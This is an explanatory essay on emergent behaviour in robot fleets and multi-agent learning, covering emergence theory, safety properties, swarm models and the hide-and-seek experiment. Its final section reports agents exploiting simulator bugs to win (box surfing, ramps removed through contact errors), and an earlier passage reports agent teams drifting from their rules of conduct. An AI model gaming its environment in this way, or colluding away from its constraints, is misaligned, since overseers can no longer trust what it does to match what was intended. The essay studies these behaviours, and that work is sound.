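# Emergent collective behaviour in robot fleets and multi-agent learning, and what it means for designing safety in advance

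## Robot fleets, emergent behaviour and safety specifications

A robot fleet is a group of robots that an operator deploys together, such as delivery robots in a hospital or driverless taxis in a city. Before the fleet starts work, its designer has to state what it must never do, such as hit a person or block a fire exit. But some of what a fleet does comes from the robots' interactions with one another and isn't written in any single robot's program. Engineers and philosophers call this emergent behaviour. A traffic jam is a familiar example, because no driver intends to cause one and nobody could find it by studying one car. Researchers disagree about how far emergent behaviour prevents people from designing safeguards for a large fleet in advance.

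An agent is a robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. An engineer can write a policy by hand ("if anything stands within one metre, stop"), or the agent can learn one. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy so that rewarded actions become more likely. The learned policy is often a neural network, a mass of numbers that a person cannot easily read as rules. In joint training, several agents learn in the same environment, so each one learns while the others change. They can learn tactics that nobody meant to teach them. For instance, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to barricade themselves behind boxes.

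Some robot fleets take orders from a central computer, but the robots in a swarm coordinate through local sensing and communication. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of a swarm that runs the cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The robots collect jackets, store them in small boxes and bring them back. Each robot has cameras or laser sensors and a short-range radio link, so it knows roughly where its neighbours are but nothing about the rest of the swarm. Nobody programs the swarm's collective behaviour directly. It emerges from the robots' interactions with each other and with the guests, and it can include blocking a doorway as well as returning jackets.

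### Three kinds of emergence

"Emergent" has several meanings, and the differences matter to safety engineers. The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002).

A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it and its parts cannot. For example, a circle has a shape, but the points that make it up do not. The shape follows from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre. A strongly emergent property would also have causal powers of its own that no facts about the parts could explain, even in principle. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

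Weak emergence lies between the two. Bedau defines a property as weakly emergent if it is nominally emergent and can be derived from the complete facts about the parts, "but only by simulation". Simulation here means stepping through every local interaction in order, with no formula that gives the answer directly.

Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing shape, leaves fragments behind and sends small patterns moving across the grid. The only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to let it run. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Under a simpler rule, by which a cell comes to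 life as soon as it has a living neighbour and never dies, anyone can describe the grid a million steps ahead without computing the steps between. This difference does not depend on computing speed, because even an imaginary calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through the R pentomino's history step by step.

Robot fleets, like the R pentomino, show weak emergence. What each robot does follows from its policy, hardware and surroundings, and there is no need to suppose that the fleet has extra causal powers. Nominal emergence is too broad a category to be useful, since it includes even the average distance between robots, a property no single robot has. When behaviour is weakly emergent, it can be derived, but the derivation requires a simulation that starts from all the relevant facts. Bedau counts external inputs and chance events among these facts. In the cloakroom, they include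 the guests, so a simulation yields the swarm's behaviour for only one assumed crowd on one assumed evening.

Two variants of the game are more encouraging for designers. If cells need exactly three living neighbours both to be born and to survive, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small stable or blinking shapes. If they need exactly two for both, nearly every starting pattern spreads chaotically without end. Nobody can tell which exact pattern will result in either variant without running it, but the general outcome is easy to predict. That is often enough for a safety engineer, because a requirement such as "this never spreads" does not depend on the exact pattern. However, Bedau acknowledges that people learned these general laws by watching many runs, not by deducing them from the rules.

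### What the observer knows

Engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm, and biologists tend to object. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) trace such disagreements to what the observer knows. They imagine six evenly spaced objects moving round a circle at constant speed. If the objects are parts of one rigid body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, there is no emergence. If they are separate and an outside force carries them round, the emergence is nominal. If they are robots that each have a one-bit sensor and turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, the emergence is weak, because each robot's motion depends on the others. Vega and Nowzari also class the emergence as weak if the robots' controller was designed to form a circle round a target, but they do not call these robots a swarm, because the group's pattern is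 built into their instructions.

All four produce the same film. More generally, Vega and Nowzari state that for any group behaviour that arises through one type of emergence, some other system produces the same visible behaviour through the type below. They conclude that the label depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge.

Bedau had already resisted this conclusion. His definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a new Newton discovered a shortcut for some class of systems, only our opinion about what is weakly emergent would change. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he describes weak emergence as a complex pattern in the causal structure of nature. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts Jessica Wilson's 2013 objection that a definition based on what people cannot derive can only be about knowledge.

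The circle example shows that a film does not reveal the mechanism behind what it records, since four different systems look alike in it. It does not refute Bedau, because it leaves open whether each mechanism, once known, has a definite type. For a designer, the point about film is the useful one. If one of the six objects is blocked, the merry-go-round stops, while the reacting robots do something that depends on their rule. Similarly, fleets with different mechanisms may all behave well in a trial and behave differently only when something disturbs them. The designer has an advantage over someone who only watches the fleet, though, because the designer has the robots' policies.

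Designers can avoid weak emergence in a drone light show by planning every drone's path beforehand. But Vega and Nowzari suggest that avoiding it makes a system inflexible, and that a system with no weakly emergent properties is unlikely to cope in places that nobody has mapped or controlled. These are the places where people most want robots to work.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

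Computer scientists met a similar problem when they began to run several programs at once on shared data. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might want to prove about such programs into two kinds. A safety property requires that something never happens, such as two robots colliding. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every robot clearing the junction.

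*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats an execution, one complete run of the system, as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot delivers the jacket and hits nobody on the way" combines the liveness property of delivering the jacket with the safety property of hitting nobody.

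A monitor can recognise a collision when it happens, and a single collision refutes the claim that the fleet never collides. No finite test can refute the claim that every robot eventually clears the junction, because a robot that hasn't moved yet might still move later. Engineers usually add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property that can be checked with a clock. For example, the cloakroom requirements of Abeywickrama and colleagues include a rule that every robot outside the delivery area must move at least once every 100 seconds.

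Deadlock is a state in which each robot waits for another and none can move. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties because entering deadlock is a definite bad event, even though deadlock sounds like a failure of liveness. A fleet that never deadlocks can still make no progress, for example if two robots in a corridor keep sidestepping in the same direction for ever.

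Some requirements also apply to each robot, while others apply to the swarm as a whole. In the cloakroom, each robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second when it is within three metres of a guest. A robot can check that by itself, and if every robot complies, the swarm complies. Another requirement limits the swarm as a whole to coming within two metres of a person ten times in 1,000 seconds of normal operation. No robot can check this alone, and a robot that has done nothing unusual may break the limit by making the eleventh approach.

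Lamport's paper shows why a proof about each member of a group needs a further argument before it applies to the group as a whole. His example is a pair of programs that share a store with room for a fixed number of messages, where one program adds messages and the other removes them. To prove that the store never overflows, he first shows that each program, taken alone, keeps certain statements true. This is not enough, because one program can make a statement false while the other still relies on it. He therefore also shows that neither program's actions falsify the statements on which the other depends. The same problem arises when robots meet at a junction. Driving in whenever the junction looks empty is a sound rule for a robot on its own, but two robots that look at the same instant will both drive in.

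### From requirements to tests

Engineers usually build safety-critical systems in a fixed order. They write down the requirements, design a system to meet them, build it, and test it against the requirements before anyone uses it. This is called the V model because diagrams of it set each design stage opposite a testing stage. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that existing standards for autonomous systems assume this order, explicitly or implicitly, and they consider it a poor fit for emergent behaviour. The designer of a swarm writes policies for individual robots and finds out afterwards what the group does. The international standards for service and industrial robots also deal only with individual robots and do not cover swarm-level safety. To fill this gap, researchers have proposed assurance processes that run alongside development.

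Engineers cannot test every case a robot fleet might encounter. Suppose each robot can be in 100 different states, each a combination of position, speed and task. Ten robots then have 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, joint states. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, and an eleventh robot would multiply the time by 100. If the robots are interchangeable, so that it doesn't matter which robot is in which state, only about 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> cases remain, and the same computer could check them in twelve hours. But twenty interchangeable robots have more than 10<sup>22</sup> joint states. A fleet's behaviour over an evening is a sequence of these states, and there are vastly more sequences than states.

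### Three claims about unpredictability

People who call a fleet's behaviour unpredictable may mean that nobody can list all its behaviours in advance, that nobody can derive them from the robots' policies, or that tests do not represent the fleet as deployed. Writers often conflate these claims, although they have different grounds and remedies.

As the calculation shows, nobody can list every behaviour of a sizeable fleet, but this limits safety design less than people tend to suppose. Lamport gave the same fact, that there are too many possible sequences of events to test, as a reason to prove things about programs. His method uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. An invariant therefore holds throughout every execution, including those nobody has imagined, so a designer who can find one that rules out collisions does not need to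 list the fleet's behaviours.

The claim that nobody can derive the group's behaviour from the policies is, taken literally, false for robots, because weak emergence is derivable by definition and a learned policy can be run in a simulator just as a handwritten one can. But the derivation takes as much work as the simulation, covers one set of starting facts at a time, and needs facts that the policies do not contain, such as how slippery the floor is and what the guests will do. It is therefore fair to say that the behaviour of most fleets cannot be derived from the policies alone, though the same is true of a single robot in a crowd.

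Tests may not represent the deployed fleet. In the cloakroom study, Abeywickrama and colleagues validated their requirements in a simulator that reproduces a laboratory floor four metres by four, but the swarm they describe would serve up to 10,000 guests. They simulated every requirement except one, that the swarm should operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. The study was meant to demonstrate a process, so these limits are not a fault in it, but a pass in the simulator is weak evidence about how the swarm would behave in a concert hall. Larger and more varied tests can make the simulation more representative, but no amount of testing can close the gaps in the list of behaviours. Driverless taxis that have stalled together on city streets suggest that something may still affect every robot at once in a way that no trial included.

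### Well-behaved members and badly behaved groups

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (November 2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law argue that a fleet is not necessarily safe even if every robot in it passes every test that anyone can devise for a single robot. Their essay is about AI agents in general, mostly programs that trade and negotiate. They use "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each member individually, that is, by making each one act in accordance with human values. In their example, a hundred fishing boats leave a harbour and a warning of whales comes over the radio. Ninety boats turn back, and the other ten return with full holds. The question is how many will turn back next time.

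The essay gives two reasons for concern. A group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a collective, and every real environment will also contain agents that aren't aligned. The harbour example illustrates only the second reason, because the trouble starts with ten captains who ignored the warning. An operator who owns every robot in a building and installs the same software on all of them can keep out agents like those captains, at least until other people's robots share the corridor.

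Other papers support the idea that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams served the business goals better but followed their rules of conduct less closely. Agents with a narrow piece of the work overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes more generally that a system can be unsafe even when all its parts are fully compliant. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the more speculative possibility that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

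*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such studies and is sympathetic to their conclusion, but acknowledges that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The groups may only have brought out faults that their members already had. The tasks that Shen and colleagues set were also office work, which is very different from moving machines around a building. For robots, a simpler example makes the case without any theory of alignment. Suppose two robots with the rule "if anything stands within one metre, stop" meet in a corridor. Both stop and stay there. Each has obeyed its rule, but if the corridor leads to a fire exit, together they have created a hazard.

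The opposing view is that a designer can set a few limits without predicting everything else. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote their first safety requirements for the cloakroom swarm before choosing any method of producing the group's behaviour, so the swarm has to be safe "regardless of emergence". A robot may weigh no more than three kilograms and carry no more than two, and near a guest it must keep below 0.25 metres per second. At that speed a fully loaded robot has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a one-kilogram bag gains by falling 1.5 centimetres. The robots may form queues or some pattern nobody predicted, but as long as each one stays within the limits, none of them can hit a guest harder than that.

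The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bariach and Law want equal attention given to the conditions under which agents interact, and a speed limit is one such condition. They do not deny that safer agents generally make for a safer population. The main difficulty is hazards that cannot be expressed as a limit on a single robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues list the blocking of critical paths as a hazard in the cloakroom. A swarm that never moved would obey the speed limit and every rule about collisions, but it could still block a doorway. To keep the doorway clear, the designer has to know something about how robots that follow local rules come to gather in one place.

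## How simple local rules produce group patterns

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a way to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path. Every simulated bird, which he called a "boid", follows three rules: steer away from flockmates that are too close, match the speed and direction of those nearby, and move towards the middle of them. A boid ignores birds further away. When one boid turns, its neighbours turn to match it, then their neighbours do, and the turn spreads through the flock. The flock also splits to pass an obstacle, although Reynolds wrote no rule for splitting.

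Reynolds judged his flocks by eye. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995) reduced flocking to one rule and measured the result. Their agents are points that all move at the same constant speed on a square surface whose opposite edges connect, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. At each step, an agent takes the average heading of all the agents within one unit of distance, including itself, and adds a random error between −η/2 and +η/2, where η (eta) is the noise level. If η is zero, agents copy the average exactly, and if η is 2π, a full circle, they move in random directions.

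To measure how far the group moves as one, Vicsek and colleagues add up the velocities of all N agents as arrows, take the length of the total, and divide it by N times the common speed v:

v<sub>a</sub> = |**v**<sub>1</sub> + **v**<sub>2</sub> + … + **v**<sub>N</sub>| / (N v)

Physicists use a number called an order parameter to measure how closely the agents' headings align. It is 1 if all the agents head the same way, and 0.5 if three go north and one goes south. If headings are random, it is close to 0 in a large group but averages about 0.28 in a group of ten, so a small group can look partly organised by chance.

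With 300 agents and very little noise (η = 0.1), the outcome depends on how much room the agents have. On a square 25 units wide, an agent has one or two others within range on average, and the agents form separate groups that head in different directions. On a square five units wide, each has nearly 40 others within range, and all 300 end up travelling in a common direction that the rule doesn't specify.

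At a density of 0.4 agents per unit of area, a very large group loses its common motion once the noise level η exceeds about 2.9. At that threshold, an agent's error can reach 83 degrees either way, so the group can hold a course even though its members steer very badly. Just below the threshold, the order parameter grows in proportion to (2.9 − η)<sup>0.45</sup>, so order rises steeply as noise falls. A noise level 0.01 below the threshold already gives more than a third of the order found 0.1 below it. Raising the density at a fixed noise level also increases order. An operator who adds robots to the same floor might therefore push a fleet across a threshold without changing its software.

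Physicists have disagreed about whether order in such models appears gradually or in a jump. Vicsek and colleagues found a gradual change, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) still describes one with 131,044 agents, while noting that the threshold shifts with system size as well as density. According to *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models*, the answer depends on how noise enters the model. A gradual loss of order gives an operator some warning. An engineer who models errors as coming from the wheels, when they come from the sensors, may wrongly expect that warning.

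### Gathering with one bit of information

Flocking agents need to know their neighbours' headings, but robots can gather in one place with far less information. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014) used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7.4 centimetres across. Each robot's camera supplied a single bit indicating whether another robot was straight ahead. The robots had no memory and did no arithmetic, so their whole policy was four numbers: the speeds of the left and right wheels when the robot saw another robot and when it didn't.

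Gauci and colleagues chose the four wheel speeds by trying 21 values for each, which gave 194,481 policies, and running every policy in 100 simulations with ten robots. The best policy was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1), where 1 means full speed forwards and −1 full speed backwards. Under this policy, a robot reverses in a circle with a radius of 14.45 centimetres when it sees nothing and spins on the spot when it sees another robot.

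Neither movement heads towards another robot, but the robots gather because each sighting shifts the centre of a robot's circle slightly towards the robot it saw. A robot backs round its circle until another robot comes into view, then spins until it loses sight of it and starts circling again, now around the shifted centre. If the other robot stands still, each sighting reduces the distance d from it to the centre of the circle to √(d² − 4Rr), where R is the radius of the circle and r the radius of a robot. From 50 centimetres, the first sighting brings the centre about two centimetres closer. After at most ten sightings, or 84 seconds, the two robots are near enough to touch.

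Gauci and colleagues then put 40 real e-pucks in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres and ran 30 trials of 15 minutes each. In 27 trials all 40 robots ended in one cluster. In two trials one robot was left out, and in the remaining trial the robots formed two clusters, of 25 and 15, which merged when they ran for another three minutes. On average the largest cluster held 98.6% of the robots. In simulation, 1,000 robots formed a single cluster in every one of 100 runs.

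A designer could therefore predict fairly confidently that these robots will gather, but not where, because none of the four numbers refers to a place. The clusters also move. Robots at the edge that lose sight of the others shift round to another side, and the whole cluster drifts towards other clusters. If the arena had a doorway, the designer could find out whether the robots would block it only by simulating them from their actual starting positions.

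Gauci and colleagues found, surprisingly, that robots gather better if they spin on the spot when another robot comes into view than if they drive straight towards it. The sensor's range hardly matters until it becomes short. For 100 simulated robots, cutting the range to 30% of the greatest possible distance between them made almost no difference, but at 10% they ended up nearly as scattered as if they had never moved.

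Gauci and colleagues also offered a proof that two robots with this policy always meet. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found that the proof misses a case in which two robots follow each other round the same circle forever without either seeing the other. In 10,000 simulated starts with two robots, the policy failed 4.24% of the time. Steinberg and Solovey then changed one number in the policy from −0.7 to −0.18, which made the circle too small for two robots, and all 10,000 runs succeeded.

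Larger groups can get stuck in other ways. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) describes a deadlock that can occur among four or more robots. The robots stand back to back in pairs. Each sees nothing and tries to reverse, but its partner blocks it. Small random pushes free the robots in simulation, although strong ones keep them from gathering at all. Real e-pucks slip and jostle enough that this deadlock has not appeared in practice. However, Steinberg and Solovey simulated a different trap, a ring of robots around another robot, and neither noise nor slipping reliably freed the one in the middle.

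Steinberg and Solovey also proved that no policy of this four-number kind gathers every number of robots from every starting position. This is consistent with the 30 trials, because one bad start is enough to prove that a policy can fail, and the trials sampled only a few dozen. For robots that move without noise or slipping, Steinberg and Solovey showed that an even-numbered group of four or more, placed at random in a large enough area, has some chance of never gathering under the original policy. They didn't show that this chance is large. It may well be negligible for collecting jackets, but a designer who wants to promise that something never happens can't ignore it.

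### When extra robots reduce output

Robots working in the same space get in each other's way. In *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, Lerman and Galstyan (2002) studied robots that collect small pucks from the floor, a standard test task. If the robots only have to pick up the pucks, a larger group always collects more, but each extra robot adds less than the one before. If they also have to carry the pucks to a home area at the edge of the arena, crowding near home can make a larger group slower than a smaller one.

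*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, 2004) sets out the model in detail. The model counts how many robots are searching, carrying a puck home or avoiding a collision, rather than following each robot. The number searching falls when robots find pucks or meet other robots, and rises when robots deliver a puck or finish avoiding a collision. An equation for each group gives the rate at which its size changes, and a computer solves the equations together.

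A rough calculation shows why output can fall. In the model, a robot that meets nobody takes 16 seconds to carry a puck home. In a group of N robots, where each avoidance takes a seconds, the trip takes

16 × (1 + 0.08 × a × N) seconds.

If the avoidance time, a, stayed at three seconds, output would level off as the group grew but never drop. In simulations, though, avoidance takes longer in larger groups, because a robot that dodges one neighbour often runs into the next. Suppose avoidance takes three seconds for a lone robot (the formula counts the robot itself) and half a second more for each robot added. Suppose also that pucks are always plentiful, so searching takes no time.

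| Robots | Seconds per avoidance | Seconds per trip | Deliveries per minute, whole group | Deliveries per minute, each robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 25 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 48 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 112 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 336 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Someone who tested one robot and then two would measure a gain of almost 60% and might order 20, but 20 robots would deliver fewer pucks than two. The half-second figure is invented, and changing it would move the peak, but the shape of the curve matches what Lerman and colleagues found. They simulated groups of one to ten robots with 20 pucks, and the time to finish first fell and then rose as the group grew, in good agreement with their equations.

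Earlier researchers had run into the same difficulty but could not see how performance changed across the full range of group sizes. Lerman and colleagues describe a study by Nitz and others, who simulated up to five robots. Robots that signalled to each other did better as the group grew to about four, after which performance levelled off and even declined. Robots that did not signal were still improving at five, where the simulations stopped. The results did not show how adding more robots would affect performance in either case.

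The layout of the floor matters as much as the number of robots. In experiments by Sugawara and coworkers, doubling the number of robots that did not signal halved the time needed. Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the home area, which was in the centre of Sugawara's arena and therefore less crowded. In a cloakroom, moving the counter away from the wall might prevent jams better than any change to the robots' software.

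### Gridlock

Crowding can also stop a group altogether. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, simulated robots that each head for a random destination and receive a new one on arrival. A robot stops when another is close in front of it, but it can still turn on the spot. If the robots always aim straight for their destinations, they get stuck in small clusters. Liu and colleagues added random variation to the headings so that a blocked robot would eventually turn far enough to find a way out.

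Adding a little variation makes traffic worse. It frees the robots from small jams, but they then collect in one large jam that holds nearly all of them, and almost none reach their destinations. Above a critical amount of variation, the large jam dissolves and traffic flows, but any further variation only lengthens the journeys. The best setting is therefore just above the one that produces gridlock, so an operator who tunes the robots for output will tend to run the fleet uncomfortably close to gridlock.

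Liu and colleagues derived a formula for the critical amount of variation by comparing the time a robot takes to run into the large jam with the time it takes to escape. For their simulated arena, a square 20 times as wide as the robots' sensing range, the formula gives a typical deviation of about 47 degrees for 16 robots, 59 degrees for 32 and 83 degrees for 64. A deviation of 70 degrees would therefore keep 32 robots moving but leave 64 in gridlock. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the derivation overestimates how hard it is to leave a jam. The formula breaks down at around 183 robots, where the required variation becomes infinite.

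In *Single file motion of robot swarms* (2024), Liu and colleagues observed small wheeled robots following one another in a line in a laboratory. As the number of robots rose, their motion changed from free flow to stop-and-go waves, much like car traffic on a motorway.

### Equations for group averages

The foraging and traffic results suggest that Vega and Nowzari go too far when they write that predicting emergence is a contradiction in terms because the only way to learn what a group will do is to "press play and find out". Lerman and colleagues can solve their equations for 5,000 robots as quickly as for five, and Liu and colleagues' formulas come close to the best group size and noise level found in simulation. These methods predict averages, such as deliveries per minute, rather than the path of any one robot. They also depend partly on running simulations. Liu and colleagues assumed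 a single round jam because they had seen one in their simulations, which fits Bedau's remark that people learn the general laws of such systems by watching many runs.

Equations for a group's average behaviour can be accurate even when the group is fairly small. Lerman and colleagues cite a model of how ants divide up their work in which the averaged equations agree with the full random process for as few as ten ants. They also cite a robot study with similar agreement for 16 to 24 robots. In larger groups, chance differences between individuals tend to cancel out.

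The same local rule can work in a larger group and fail in a smaller one, as an experiment by Ijspeert and others shows. Two to six robots had to pull four sticks out of the ground, and each stick needed two robots. A robot that found a stick gripped it and waited for help. With more robots than sticks, robots could wait indefinitely because another was always free to help. With fewer robots than sticks, waiting indefinitely led to deadlock, with every robot holding a stick and waiting for the others. Whether deadlock happens depends on the ratio of robots to sticks, which appears nowhere in the robots' program.

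Suppose that four robots are working on four sticks, each of which takes two robots to pull out. The robots never let go, and the experimenter replaces each stick after it comes out. A searching robot is only 35% as likely to grip a stick that another robot is holding as it is to grip a free one. In the averaged equations of Lerman and colleagues, the system settles at about three robots gripping and one searching, and sticks come out at a steady rate for ever. But whenever three real robots are gripping, the fourth has a nearly even chance of gripping the free stick before it helps another robot. Eventually this happens, and all four robots wait for ever. With 4,000 robots and 4,000 sticks, the equations would be right in practice, because the system would stop only if about a thousand searching robots all gripped free sticks instead of helping others.

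Lerman and colleagues warn that averages also mislead near a threshold, where random fluctuations become large. Small differences between runs can then determine whether traffic flows or jams, and an average over both outcomes describes neither. They also assume in their equations that robots and pucks are spread evenly over the floor. This assumption fails when robots crowd at a counter or doorway, which is the kind of situation a safety engineer worries about. The formulas of Liu and colleagues have a related weakness because, outside the large jam, they treat every encounter as one between two robots, while in a dense crowd many robots meet at once.

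The equations also assume that a robot's next action depends on its present state, not on a long memory, and they usually treat the robots as identical. Hunt (2026) points out in *Temperament Engineering* that no two robots are identical. Batteries run down, sensors drift and motors differ, so some robots in any fleet are faster or more easily blocked than others. These differences can help, as they did when irregularities freed the e-pucks from deadlock, but a model with identical robots leaves them out.

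Lerman and colleagues suggested a way round some of these problems, which is to design the robots so that the equations fit them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, do roughly this with a system called PhySwarm. It describes the swarm by its density, the number of robots per unit of area at each place. Each phase of a task, such as searching or carrying, has its own density ρ, which changes according to

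∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(**u**ρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R.

The first term on the right describes robots moving at a velocity **u**, for example towards food or away from a wall. The second describes them spreading from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate set by D. The third accounts for robots that switch from one phase to another. Unlike the foraging equations, this one tracks where the robots are.

Each robot then moves at the velocity **u** − (D/ρ)∇ρ, so it follows the general flow while moving away from the densest part of the crowd. A neural network sets the strength of these effects, within fixed bounds, based on what the robot senses. Training rewards the network for success at the task and penalises it when the swarm departs from the equation.

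Jin and colleagues tested PhySwarm in simulation and on e-puck robots, using foraging, search and rescue, and moving through a narrow corridor as tasks. In foraging, it delivered more than a conventional hand-written controller and continued to deliver, though more slowly, after some robots failed. The gap between the swarm's actual density and the density predicted by the equation stayed within limits, but it widened temporarily when the robots changed phase or pressed into the corridor, which is when a designer most needs the prediction to be right.

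A density equation describes a group of robots exactly only in the limit of so many robots that their density is smooth, and a few e-pucks are far from that limit. The equation can help a designer estimate how crowded a doorway will get, but two robots can collide even when the density around them is low. Engineers have other tools for what averages miss, including automated searches for group behaviours that nobody has thought of and formal proofs that some behaviours cannot occur.

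## The hide-and-seek experiment

Gauci and colleagues could test every candidate policy for their gathering robots. A neural network has far too many possible settings for that, so engineers let it learn from rewards. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents this way to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to build forts, and then to break into them in a way the team had not expected. If robots that train together can do the same, a safety rule written before training may not cover what they end up doing.

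### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and a random arrangement of fixed walls and rooms. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only if they are in a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view.

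A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 40% (96 steps), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, each hider receives +1 for each step in which all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10. No agent receives anything for touching a box or a ramp.

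Baker and colleagues used a standard form of reinforcement learning. A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward an agent will collect from each situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action a little more likely. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 82% as much as an immediate one, so agents can learn useful actions in the preparation phase even though they earn no reward during it.

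### Self-play and the autocurriculum

In self-play, agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Here a single network controls every agent on both teams, but each agent acts on its own observations. As the network gets better at hiding, it also gets better at seeking, so agents always face opponents of similar skill. This helps because a beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better.

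Self-play also changes what there is to learn. At first, a ramp is useless to a seeker because the hiders are running about in the open. Once most hiders sit in forts, chasing earns little reward, and a seeker that happens to push a ramp against a fort earns a lot. The scoring hasn't changed, but the hiders have given the seekers a new problem. When the seekers solve it, they give the hiders a new problem. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, a term they take from Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind.

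Baker and colleagues observed six stages. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts the last at 458 million episodes, and the other figures come from their paper.

| Episodes so far | What the agents learned | What it did to the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside | Seekers can no longer catch sight of hiders by chasing |
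| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | Walls no longer protect hiders |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | Seekers can no longer bring a ramp to the fort |
| 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | Locking the ramps no longer protects hiders |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Seekers have no box to ride |

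Agents on the same team also learned to share the work. Hiders often fetched a box each. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. They had some reason to, because the agents then went about 270 million episodes without a new strategy, nearly two and a half times as long as all their previous training. A tester who stopped after 100 million of these episodes would have concluded that the agents had nothing left to discover. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine about the box riding, which the team named box surfing.

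### Box surfing and other exploits

Surfing is possible because the simulator moves an agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not the agent is on the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab the box and move, taking the box with it.

A robot on wheels could not do this, so the rule is wrong for wheeled robots. Wheels drive a robot forwards by pushing backwards on whatever is under them. On top of a box, they push the box backwards as hard as they push the robot forwards, so if the robot is holding on to the box, neither moves. The rule is roughly right for a drone, because a drone pushes against the air and a strong enough one could drag along the box it was sitting on.

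When OpenAI announced the results, it wrote that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The trade site Packt Hub lists several other exploits from the announcement. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the arena, hiders would occasionally pick up a box and run away with it for ever, and Baker and colleagues note that the boxes shielded them from view. Hiders also removed ramps from the arena by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

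### What the result depended on

The six stages did not appear under all conditions. They depended heavily on batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the network. With the usual batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents reached ramp defence in 34 hours. Batches of 32,000 were also enough, but with 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached that stage. The critic also needed access to the full state of the arena during training, including what the agents could not see. When it was given only the agents' own view, agents trained with the same computing power never got past ramp use.

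The number of stages also depended on the arena. Baker and colleagues saw all six even with one agent on each team and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as they kept the random walls. Without walls, larger teams reached only four stages. Teams of one reached only two, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields instead of building forts. An engineer who had tested only this last setup would have seen nothing resembling surfing.

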